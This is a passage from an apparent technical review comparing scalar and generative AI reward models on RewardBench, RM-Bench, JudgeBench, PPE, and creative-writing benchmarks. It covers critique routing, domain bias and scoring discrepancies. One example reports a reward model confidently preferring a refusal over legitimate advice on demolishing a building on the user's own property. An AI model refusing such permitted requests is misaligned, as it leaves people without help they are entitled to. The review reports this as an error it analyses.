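CAMEL's headline result of 82.9% comes from the version that always writes a critique, so it isn't evidence for routing. The routed version keeps about 70% of the improvement from critiques. Fast-Slow Thinking RM keeps all of it, but writes critiques for 54% of pairs on RewardBench, compared with CAMEL's 33%.

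CAMEL's routed version generated an average of 298 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 505 on RM-Bench, compared with about 900 and 1,100 for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On JudgeBench it generated 1,114, because two-thirds of the pairs needed a critique. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy comparison with RM-R1 is less certain, because they list another 32-billion-parameter version at 89.0% on RewardBench, while Chen and colleagues reported 91.4% for it. CAMEL leads by 3.4 points on the first figure and 1.0 on the second.

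Fast-Slow Thinking RM used 39.1% fewer tokens on RewardBench than its always-reasoning version, 22.3% fewer on RM-Bench and 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench. Average waiting time fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds per pair, which is still about 160 times as long as a quick verdict takes.

Skipping critiques saves fewer tokens than the number skipped might suggest, because uncertain pairs tend to get longer critiques. With a threshold of 3, CAMEL wrote critiques for the most uncertain 10% of RewardBench pairs, and they averaged about 1,020 tokens. With a threshold of 7, it wrote them for 74% of pairs, and the average fell to about 750 tokens.

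### Which tasks get a critique

Zhu and colleagues don't report CAMEL's routing by domain, but Wu and colleagues do for their own model. The table shows that routing for the 4-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench.

| Domain | Pairs given a critique (%) | Accuracy, never (%) | Accuracy, always (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 61.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Maths | 92.6 | 73.1 | 87.2 |
| Code | 98.8 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
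| Safety | 16.6 | 92.1 | 93.4 |

The routing makes sense for maths, where critiques add 14.1 points, and for safety, where they add little and the model rarely writes them. In chat, the model writes critiques for 61% of pairs but gains at most 0.8 points. It also writes them for 91% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, even though always writing a critique lowers accuracy on these questions from 63.6% to 58.0%. The routing signals measure doubt but not whether reasoning would resolve it, a distinction that Xu and colleagues tried to build into their router.

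The 8-billion-parameter version is less selective. On RM-Bench it writes critiques for 73% of code pairs, 67% of chat pairs and 40% of safety pairs.

### Confident mistakes

A router can't help when the quick verdict is confidently wrong. Among quick verdicts above CAMEL's confidence threshold, 3.0% were wrong on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench. Critiques would have corrected 44% of these errors on RM-Bench, but only about 16% on each of the other two.

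In one case, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One response refuses, and the other gives advice on safe and legal demolition. The second is labelled as better in the benchmark, but CAMEL chose the refusal with a c of 5.62, or odds of about 276 to 1. When the researchers made it write a critique anyway, the critique supported the same choice.

The router in Fast-Slow Thinking RM finds most of the errors that reasoning can fix. On RM-Bench, reasoning corrected 952 of the 8-billion-parameter version's wrong quick verdicts, and the router sent 906 of those pairs for a critique. Reasoning also made 331 correct quick verdicts wrong. A router that always chose the better of the two verdicts would reach 92.2% accuracy, compared with the actual 87.9%.

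*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for multiple-choice decisions that limits the damage from bad reasoning by combining two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 25% on the quick answer and 75% on the reasoned one. A quick answer with high probability can then outweigh a weak argument against it.

Their results also suggest that confidence thresholds are less reliable in best-of-N sampling. When their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave a response 80–90% confidence, it was right 92% of the time. Among responses it picked as the best of 32, the figure was 78%. Picking the highest score favours responses that the model overrates, so a threshold that works on individual responses can let through many more errors after selection.

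### Comparison with a well-trained scalar model

Wu and colleagues also list results for the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar family trained on 26 million preference pairs. It averages 83.2% on the same three benchmarks, which is higher than both critique-writing versions of CAMEL but 1.1 points below the routed Fast-Slow model of the same size. It scores higher than the Fast-Slow model on RewardBench (93.7% to 92.0%) and slightly higher on JudgeBench (73.4% to 73.0%), but lower on RM-Bench (82.6% to 87.9%).

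Fast-Slow Thinking RM matched or beat the scalar model overall after training on only 20,000 pairs, so reasoning seems to make up for a lot of missing data. But the scalar model needs no critiques, and it is 5.6 points more accurate than the Fast-Slow model's quick verdicts. A hybrid whose quick verdicts were as accurate as the scalar model might need far fewer critiques, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested this.

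## Domain bias in general and checkable tasks

Skywork-Reward-V2 scored higher than the Fast-Slow model on RewardBench and lower on RM-Bench. An average score hides such differences, but a policy trained on many kinds of prompt depends on the reward model's accuracy on each kind. A common claim is that scalar models do well on tasks with checkable answers and badly elsewhere, and that generative models are more consistent.

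### Five designs on one base model

In most comparisons between families, the reward models also have different base models and training sets. Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of design by building five reward models on Gemma-2-27B and giving each one as much of DeepSeek-GRM's training data as its design could use. In the table, PPE Preference and PPE Correctness are the human-choice and correctness halves of PPE.

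| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (scalar) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| PairRM (scalar) | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| CLoud (semi-scalar) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Pairwise judge (generative) | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (generative) | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

The models' training data doesn't match exactly. The scalar models and CLoud's reward head trained on the preference data from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage, except for examples with only one response. The scalar models did not train on the ordinary instruction examples or the critiques that DeepSeek-V2.5 generated for the generative models. The pairwise judge trained on both, but could use only pairs of responses during reinforcement learning.

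CLoud also differs from the original design in that one Gemma model wrote the critiques and a second scored the responses. Liu and colleagues couldn't filter CLoud's training critiques because the critiques had no scores to compare with the labels.

### Measuring the unevenness

Liu and colleagues conclude that scalar and semi-scalar models are biased towards checkable tasks, and that their own method produces a generative model with significantly less bias. They don't measure bias directly, but their scores can be used for a rough estimate, which isn't in the paper. Subtracting the five models' average on each benchmark from each model's score removes differences in difficulty. The gap between a model's highest and lowest adjusted scores then shows how uneven its performance is.

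For example, the Bradley–Terry model is 4.2 points above average on PPE Correctness and 4.8 below average on RMB, so its range is 9.0.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −2.3 | +2.3 | +4.2 | −4.8 | 9.0 |
| PairRM | +3.1 | −0.2 | +2.3 | −4.5 | 7.5 |
| CLoud | −2.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise judge | −0.6 | −1.8 | −3.7 | +2.1 | 5.8 |
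| DeepSeek-GRM | +2.0 | −1.3 | −2.7 | +6.3 | 9.0 |

On this measure, DeepSeek-GRM is as uneven as the Bradley–Terry model, though it is strong on different benchmarks, and the semi-scalar model is the most even. But the calculation uses only four benchmarks and has no error bars. Differences in test set-up can also change scores by more than the gaps in the table. For example, GPT-4o scores 57.6% on PPE Correctness in Liu and colleagues' paper and 67.1% in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

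CLoud's result is also partly an artefact of the method. The average combines two scalar models with two generative ones, so a design that falls between the two types will be close to that average.

The choice of comparison group matters even more. Liu and colleagues also list scores for nine public models. Measured against the average of those nine, the ranges are 15.2 for Bradley–Terry, 13.0 for PairRM, 10.2 for CLoud, 5.9 for the pairwise judge and 4.9 for DeepSeek-GRM. This order fits their conclusion. However, five of the nine are general language models acting as judges, so it isn't surprising that the generative models resemble them. The matched group is better for comparing designs because the public models differ in size and training data, though the matched group is very small. The claim that DeepSeek-GRM is less biased therefore holds against typical models of the time, but not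 against the models most similar to it.

Two of the RewardBench figures are also doubtful. The overall score is the average of the four group scores. The group scores listed average 87.1 for the Bradley–Terry model and 81.7 for PairRM, but the reported totals are the other way round. Liu and colleagues must have swapped either the totals or the group scores. If they swapped the totals, PairRM's range in the matched comparison would fall to 6.8, while the Bradley–Terry model's would stay at 9.0. The Bradley–Terry model's overall average would also rise from 68.6 to 70.0, level with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9.

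### Safety and code

The detailed results show where the differences are more reliably than a single measure of bias does. RMB has a helpfulness half and a harmlessness half. PPE Correctness has five parts: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (explicit instructions).

| Model | RMB helpfulness | RMB harmlessness | PPE code | Other PPE Correctness |
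|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.5 | 42.3 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| PairRM | 71.6 | 44.8 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| CLoud | 72.9 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Pairwise judge | 67.2 | 62.4 | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 71.4 | 66.6 | 50.1 | 62.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM scores higher than the Bradley–Terry model on RMB only because of its harmlessness results, and it is 2.1 points behind on helpfulness. It also trails the Bradley–Terry model on PPE Correctness, where code accounts for over half of the deficit and the average gap on the other four parts is about 4 points.

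The Bradley–Terry model chose the safer of two responses on RMB 51.0% of the time, little better than guessing. Scalar models don't all share this weakness. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list an earlier Skywork model, also scalar and built on Gemma 2 27B, at 59.9% on the best-of-N part of the harmlessness test. The Bradley–Terry model scored 33.6% on that part, and even with 32 votes DeepSeek-GRM scored 58.0%.

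The more likely cause is training that the scalar models didn't receive. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.0 on RMB, 9.1 points above the Bradley–Terry model. Removing the ordinary instruction data lowered its score to 63.2, so that data may explain some of the gap. The critiques from DeepSeek-V2.5 may explain more of it, because they show how that larger model judges unsafe requests. Liu and colleagues didn't test a scalar model that had also been trained on this data.

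### Why the scalar models led on checkable answers

Liu and colleagues suggest that a scalar model picks up hidden features of questions and answers, while a generative model has to reason well enough to examine each response. A wrong program may differ from a right one in many small ways, and a scalar model trained on labelled pairs can learn to score programs by those differences without finding the bug. A generative model's critique is only useful if it identifies the bug.

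Wang and colleagues' work on natural language feedback gives a less favourable account, in which the score tracks detail instead of correctness. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish the two accounts, because rewarding detail raises accuracy whenever correct answers tend to be more detailed. They lead to different predictions for new responses, where detail and correctness may no longer be correlated.

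Both generative models scored 50% on code, the rate for guessing. Ties can't be the main reason, since the pairwise judge has to pick a winner and did no better. Random errors between critiques can't be either, because voting over 32 outputs left DeepSeek-GRM at 49.9%. Filtering the critiques with the meta reward model raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on explicit instructions from 59.8% to 70.4%, above the Bradley–Terry model's 66.0%, but its accuracy on code rose only to 50.8%. The critiques of code apparently contained almost no information about which program worked.

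*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes judges' difficulty with code to the training reward. In its experiments, rewarding only the verdict didn't teach a judge to recognise correct code. Rewarding sound reasons as well led to large gains on the code sections of RM-Bench and JudgeBench. When the reward left out the verdict, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

DeepSeek-GRM did beat the Bradley–Terry model on one test of correctness, ReaLMistake, by 72.2% to 69.3%. The task is to judge whether a single response contains an error. The figures are ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good response is scored above a randomly chosen faulty one. This test puts a Bradley–Terry model at a disadvantage because it compares scores across prompts, and the training loss doesn't determine how those scores compare. DeepSeek-GRM's training had also included single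 responses.

### Reference answers and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues offer two ways to narrow the gap on checkable tasks. One is to show the judge the correct answer, which raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6%.

| Part of PPE Correctness | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
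| IFEval | 59.8 | 75.9 |

The gain shows that the model can compare an answer with a reference, which is easier than judging the answer without one. The Bradley–Terry model had no reference, so the gain doesn't show which design is better. If a reference exists, a simple program can often check the answer. A generative judge is useful mainly where a correct answer can take many forms, such as an explanation or an unusually written formula.

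The other suggestion is longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench prompts. It scored 95.6% in the Reasoning group, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM and about 90% for the scalar models. But it scored only 73.3% in the Safety group, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-GRM, and its overall score was lower than DeepSeek-GRM's (84.9% vs. 86.0%). Longer reasoning shifted the bias here instead of removing it, though DeepSeek-R1 is also a much larger model with different training, so the length of its reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

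Liu, Zeng and colleagues list JudgeBench results that give a cleaner test, because they include one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table compares o3-mini with GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
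| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

Raising the judge's effort from low to high added 20.4 points in reasoning and 16.7 in coding, but only about 4 in each of the other groups. The scalar model's lead in code therefore disappears once the judge reasons well enough. Its lead on knowledge questions remains, perhaps because more reasoning can't supply facts the judge doesn't know. However, judging by its scores, the coding group appears to contain only 42 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 points.

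### How training shifts a judge's strengths

Generative judges can differ in domain bias even when they share a base model. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to write different kinds of critique. A "breadth" critique covers many criteria. A "depth" critique first solves the task, then uses that solution to judge the responses on a few criteria. The mixed version, Mix-GRM, learned to write breadth critiques for matters of preference and depth critiques for matters of correctness.

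Each judge was fine-tuned on 9,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on another 21,000. The table gives average accuracy on preference and correctness tasks from five benchmarks.

| Critique style | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
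| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Two of their examples show how each style goes wrong. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is Pakistan's puppet, the depth judge focused on the history and chose a detailed answer in English, while the breadth judge identified that the answer was in the wrong language. On a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely, the breadth judge preferred a wrong answer because that answer discussed every option, while the depth judge worked out the reaction and chose correctly.

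Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of each style depends strictly on the task. The results before reinforcement learning fit that conclusion, but after training the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preference and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness. If a judge can have only one style, solving the task first looks like the better choice.

Reinforcement learning can also damage a judge in some domains while improving it in others. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM with KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found that 0.08 was the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on the harmlessness half of RMB and on RewardBench's Chat group, and became biased towards other domains.

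They give no accuracy figures for these failures. However, DeepSeek-GRM's entire lead on RMB comes from harmlessness, so a generative format alone doesn't guarantee strong performance there. The penalty probably helps by preserving what the model learned during fine-tuning.

### FARE and training for reasoning tasks

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges specifically for reasoning tasks. They trained these judges, called FARE, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two responses, finding the faulty step in a solution, rating a single response, checking an answer against a reference, and checking an answer without one.

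About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. To make the rest, the researchers inserted errors into correct uses of software tools, and collected answers from 12 language models to problems with known solutions. The training itself is simple:

1. The judge writes four evaluations of each example in a batch.
2. The researchers keep one evaluation that reached the right verdict, chosen at random, and drop the example if none did.
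3. They fine-tune the judge on what remains, then repeat the process with the updated judge and a new batch.

FARE's training method resembles STaR-SFT, which failed to improve Mahan and colleagues' judge on familiar data. But FARE uses far more data and many more kinds of task, and each training step continues from the latest version of the judge.

FARE-20B scored 74.4% on PPE Correctness, slightly above the 72.8% scored by the 70-billion-parameter version of J1. Much of this ability came from its base model, gpt-oss-20B, which already scored 71.7%. FARE-8B scored 63.8%, which is 3.3 points above the model it was trained from but one point below the standard Qwen3-8B. FARE's training made a larger difference on JudgeBench, where FARE-20B judged 64.3% of pairs correctly in both response orders, compared with 59.4% for its base model.

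The FARE models remained weak on code. On MBPP-Plus, FARE-20B scored 59.3% and FARE-8B 55.7%, and voting over 32 outputs lowered both scores. The Bradley–Terry model in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored 68.8% on the same test, even though it used an older base model and far less data.

Unlike RM-R1 and the depth judges, FARE doesn't solve the problem before judging. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a wrong solution can badly mislead the judge, and that solving a problem is harder than evaluating an answer to it. But Zhang and colleagues' depth judges improved on correctness, which is evidence against this argument as a general rule. The objection to solving first is stronger for problems the judge usually gets wrong.

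FARE also supports the case for references. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult answers to check against a reference, FARE-20B was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Math-Verify, a rule-based program. References can therefore be valuable even where a program is available, because a program may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Another way to address the problem with code is to give the judge tools. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge access to reference answers, checklists and a way to run Python, with instructions on when to use each. They report better results than ordinary judges on reward benchmarks. Running a program can reveal a bug that a judge would miss when reading the code, but someone still has to choose inputs that trigger it.

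### Scores on newer tests

The next table gives results on RewardBench 2 and PPE Correctness. The DeepSeek-GRM score on RewardBench 2 comes from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Dashes mark missing results.

| Model | Family | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, with corrected pairs | Scalar | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 83.4 |
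| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 76.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Generative | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| FARE-20B | Generative | – | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | Generative | – | 87.0 |

The best small scalar models still score well above the specialised generative judges on checkable answers, and the top one matches GPT-5. Output format alone is unlikely to explain this lead. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model is also scalar, yet it scores 20 points lower than the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on PPE Correctness. The Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 share their training data but differ by more than 8 points. Differences in data and base model can change scores by more than the 6.9 points that separate Bradley–Terry and DeepSeek-GRM in the matched comparison.

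Neither family leads consistently in other comparisons. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative models do better where scalar models fall short in some cases on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, but don't beat them consistently. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that generative models are ahead in reasoning on long answers.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a judge that uses learned scoring criteria with a Skywork scalar model. On RewardBench 2, the judge was far better at deciding whether a response followed precise instructions, scoring 81.9% to the scalar model's 64.1%. On safety, the scalar model scored 96.7% and the judge 72.4%, the opposite of the pattern in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The paper attributes this lead to a dedicated set of safety preferences in the scalar model's training data.

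## Creative writing and style: conflicting results

Benchmark results conflict on whether reward models that give reasons for their preferences judge creative writing better than scalar models do. Stories have no reference answer, and no program can check their quality. If scalar models do well on checkable tasks by learning features that correct answers tend to share, they should do worse on creative writing than models that give reasons. One recent benchmark seems to confirm this by a margin of 29 points, but a scalar model scores higher on another, and the two families tie on a third.

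The studies differ in who labelled the pairs, whether researchers trained the generative models as judges or only prompted them, and whether the scalar models had been trained on similar writing. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but some of the numbers need checking first.

### The headline from WritingPreferenceBench

The 29-point margin comes from WritingPreferenceBench. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to collect pairs of texts without objective flaws, so that the texts differed only in creativity, style and emotional effect. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable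 and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. That left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres.

Ying and colleagues report that scalar models average 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing, while generative reward models reach 81.8%. They conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. Their results for individual models are less clear.

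| Model | Family | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

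The 81.8% figure comes from the best of three models in the better of two languages, while the 52.7% figure is an average over all the scalar models and both languages. The generative models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, and the scalar models average 52.3% and 53.1%. Comparing averages reduces the generative models' lead to 14.7 points in English and 9.0 in Chinese.

Most of the remaining lead comes from one version of RM-R1, which reasons before giving its verdict. The other two versions average about 60% in English, slightly less than the scalar RM-Mistral-7B. The two 7-billion-parameter versions differ by 25 points, so the starting model matters more here than the family.

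The scalar average in English appears to include a duplicated row. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and score 48.0% and 49.0% in the eighth. AceMath-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model for checking mathematics, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a general reward model almost four times its size, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. Counting the row once raises the average to 54.2%. As a maths model, AceMath-7B is also an unusual choice to represent scalar models in a test of poetry and fiction.

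### A second measurement of the best model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also tested the Qwen2.5 version of RM-R1 on WritingPreferenceBench and report 59.8%. That is far below both original scores, so a difference in language can't explain the gap. Their own generative judge, which writes a list of criteria before comparing the texts, scored highest in their comparison, at 63.2%.

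Parts of the original paper also fit poorly with the high score. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues give 62.5% as the accuracy of the best bilingual reward model, which matches the 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 and not the Qwen2.5 one. Elsewhere they give the best generative result in Chinese as 64.5%, but their table has 73.3%. The Qwen2.5 model's score of 85.9% on English scripts is also strange, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 23, as every other reward model's score there does.

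The evidence that generative models have a large advantage depends on a single score, 81.8%, which a second group could not match. That score may still be right, and Xu, Liu and colleagues may have run the model differently. But if 59.8% is closer to the truth in English, the generative average there falls to about 60%, and the lead over the scalar models falls to between 5 and 8 points.

### What WritingPreferenceBench measures

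Ying and colleagues describe the paired texts as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long preferred texts account for much of the difference. A judge that gives long texts higher scores would still have an advantage, and the score of a rule that always picks the longer text would help readers interpret the other results.

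The filter for objective errors may also have missed some. Under the annotators' guidelines, a score of 1 can mean that a text is in the wrong language or follows a rigid template, and the median rejected Chinese text scored 1. Some pairs may therefore test whether a model can detect an obvious fault.

Ying and colleagues also emphasise how widely accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, scalar models range from 18.2% to 81.8%, but that is the difference between 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so chance could account for a lot of the spread. The results on English scripts are more puzzling, because 13 of the 14 general language models that the researchers prompted to act as judges scored below 50%. With only about 23 pairs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that these models share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

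The prompted judges' results are also evidence against the conclusion about reasoning, because they suggest that written reasoning isn't enough to recognise good writing. These judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 68.7%.

### RMGAP: fitting a requested style

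WritingPreferenceBench assumes that one text is better for everybody. Zhou and Li started from the opposite assumption, that the best response depends on who is asking, and built RMGAP by writing the responses first and the final prompts afterwards:

1. For each original prompt, they chose four style profiles. A profile sets formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure on five-level scales, and any two profiles differ by at least eight levels in total.
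2. Language models wrote a response to fit each profile.
3. A language model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a need that this response would meet best.
4. Language models reworded each new prompt twice.

In one example, the responses all define armed robbery. The new prompt for a short, formal definition comes from someone preparing documents for a criminal case, while the prompt for a long, chatty one comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to match each prompt with its response.

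The final benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, 253 of which are writing tasks. The response labelled as preferred is the one the prompt was written for, so no one had to compare the responses to label them. Two language models checked the quality of the material, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a fifth of it by hand.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on writing, followed by averages over all four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety). The last column is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

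| Model | Writing (%) | All domains (%) | Best of four (%) | Same ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 67.7 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 65.6 | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 64.9 | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B verifier, probability of "Yes" | 62.4 | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

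The scalar model beats the 7-billion-parameter verifier by 5.3 points on writing and ties overall with a generative model almost 30 times its size. The generative models are relatively weak on writing. Qwen3-235B leads the scalar model by almost 5 points on reasoning tasks when it ranks the responses, but trails it by 2 points on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that generative models give less weight to the requested style when texts are long. Writing responses average 1,454 tokens, about twice as long as chat responses.

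The comparison favours the scalar model because its developers trained it on millions of preference pairs, whereas Zhou and Li only prompted their generative models. The verifier's prompt also covers relevance and factual accuracy but not style. A generative model trained as a judge, such as RM-R1, might have done better, but the benchmark's results don't include one.

### Stability under paraphrase

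The gap in the last column, 58.0% to 16.3%, is much larger than any gap in accuracy. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would give the same order all three times in 0.17% of cases. Both models are far above that, but the generative model changes its ranking for most prompts when the wording changes.

Two features of the test exaggerate the difference. Zhou and Li shuffle the responses before showing them to a model that ranks all four together, so the ranking may change because of the new order rather than the new wording. The scalar model doesn't have this problem. The measure also counts a change anywhere in the ranking, so a judge that always picked the same best response but ordered the other three at random would score below 3%. This may be why Qwen3-235B matches the scalar model in picking the best of four.

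When Qwen3-235B rates each response separately, it gives the same ranking in 40.0% of cases, still well below the scalar model, and its accuracy drops by almost 12 points. Size doesn't solve the problem either, since the 7-billion-parameter verifier is more stable than either of the large models that rank the responses together.

### The same scalar model on both benchmarks

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.1% on WritingPreferenceBench in English and 63.5% on the writing part of RMGAP. The topics overlap, and some of RMGAP's writing tasks were based on WritingPreferenceBench prompts, so the 10-point difference must come mainly from what the pairs test.

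RMGAP tests whether a model can pick the response that suits a stated need, while WritingPreferenceBench tests whether it can pick the more creative of two suitable texts. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes this model's training data as 80,000 curated public preference pairs, chosen to predict human preferences in general. Such data contain many pairs in which one response fits the request better, but probably few in which an expert picked the more original of two competent stories. A scalar model can therefore learn from them to judge how well a response fits a request without learning to judge creativity.

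RM-Mistral-7B was the best scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench, but it scored almost exactly at chance on RMGAP, getting 50.0% of pairs right and picking the best of four 25.2% of the time. It did no better on chat or safety, where similar models scored well, so a technical fault in how it was run seems more likely than a lack of ability.

### LitBench: both families trained on the same stories

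*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest comparison, because its scalar and generative models were trained on the same data. The data are pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. The preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and their upvote counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, since older posts have had more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

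| Judge | Agreement with upvotes (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, trained | 78 |
| Generative model, trained to give only a verdict | 78 |
| Generative model, trained to reason first | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58 |

Training on these stories raised small models' accuracy from about 60% to 78%, and the output format made no difference. Written reasoning lowered accuracy by 6 points. Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise when judging whether a story works, although it helps in maths and code.

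The kind of training may matter as much as the subject. The reasoning model learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which itself agrees with the upvotes only 70% of the time. Mahan and colleagues also got disappointing results when they trained a small judge to imitate GPT-4's reasoning on general preferences. Neither result shows how well reinforcement learning on the verdicts would have worked. The reasoning model also improved with size, reaching 74% at best, while the verdict-only model hardly changed.

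Filtering the data mattered more than the choice of model family. Fein and colleagues trained small Bradley–Terry models on less carefully filtered data from the same source. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs filtered without regard to posting dates, and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs filtered to account for dates but not length. The second model strongly preferred longer stories.

A high score on LitBench doesn't guarantee good judgement of other writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, a modest margin for the top and bottom of 64 stories. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance, so some of what the Bradley–Terry model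 learned from upvotes did apply to these stories.

### A generative judge for storytelling

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for generative reward models. Its judge compares two continuations of a story, given the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs for training and another 500 for testing.

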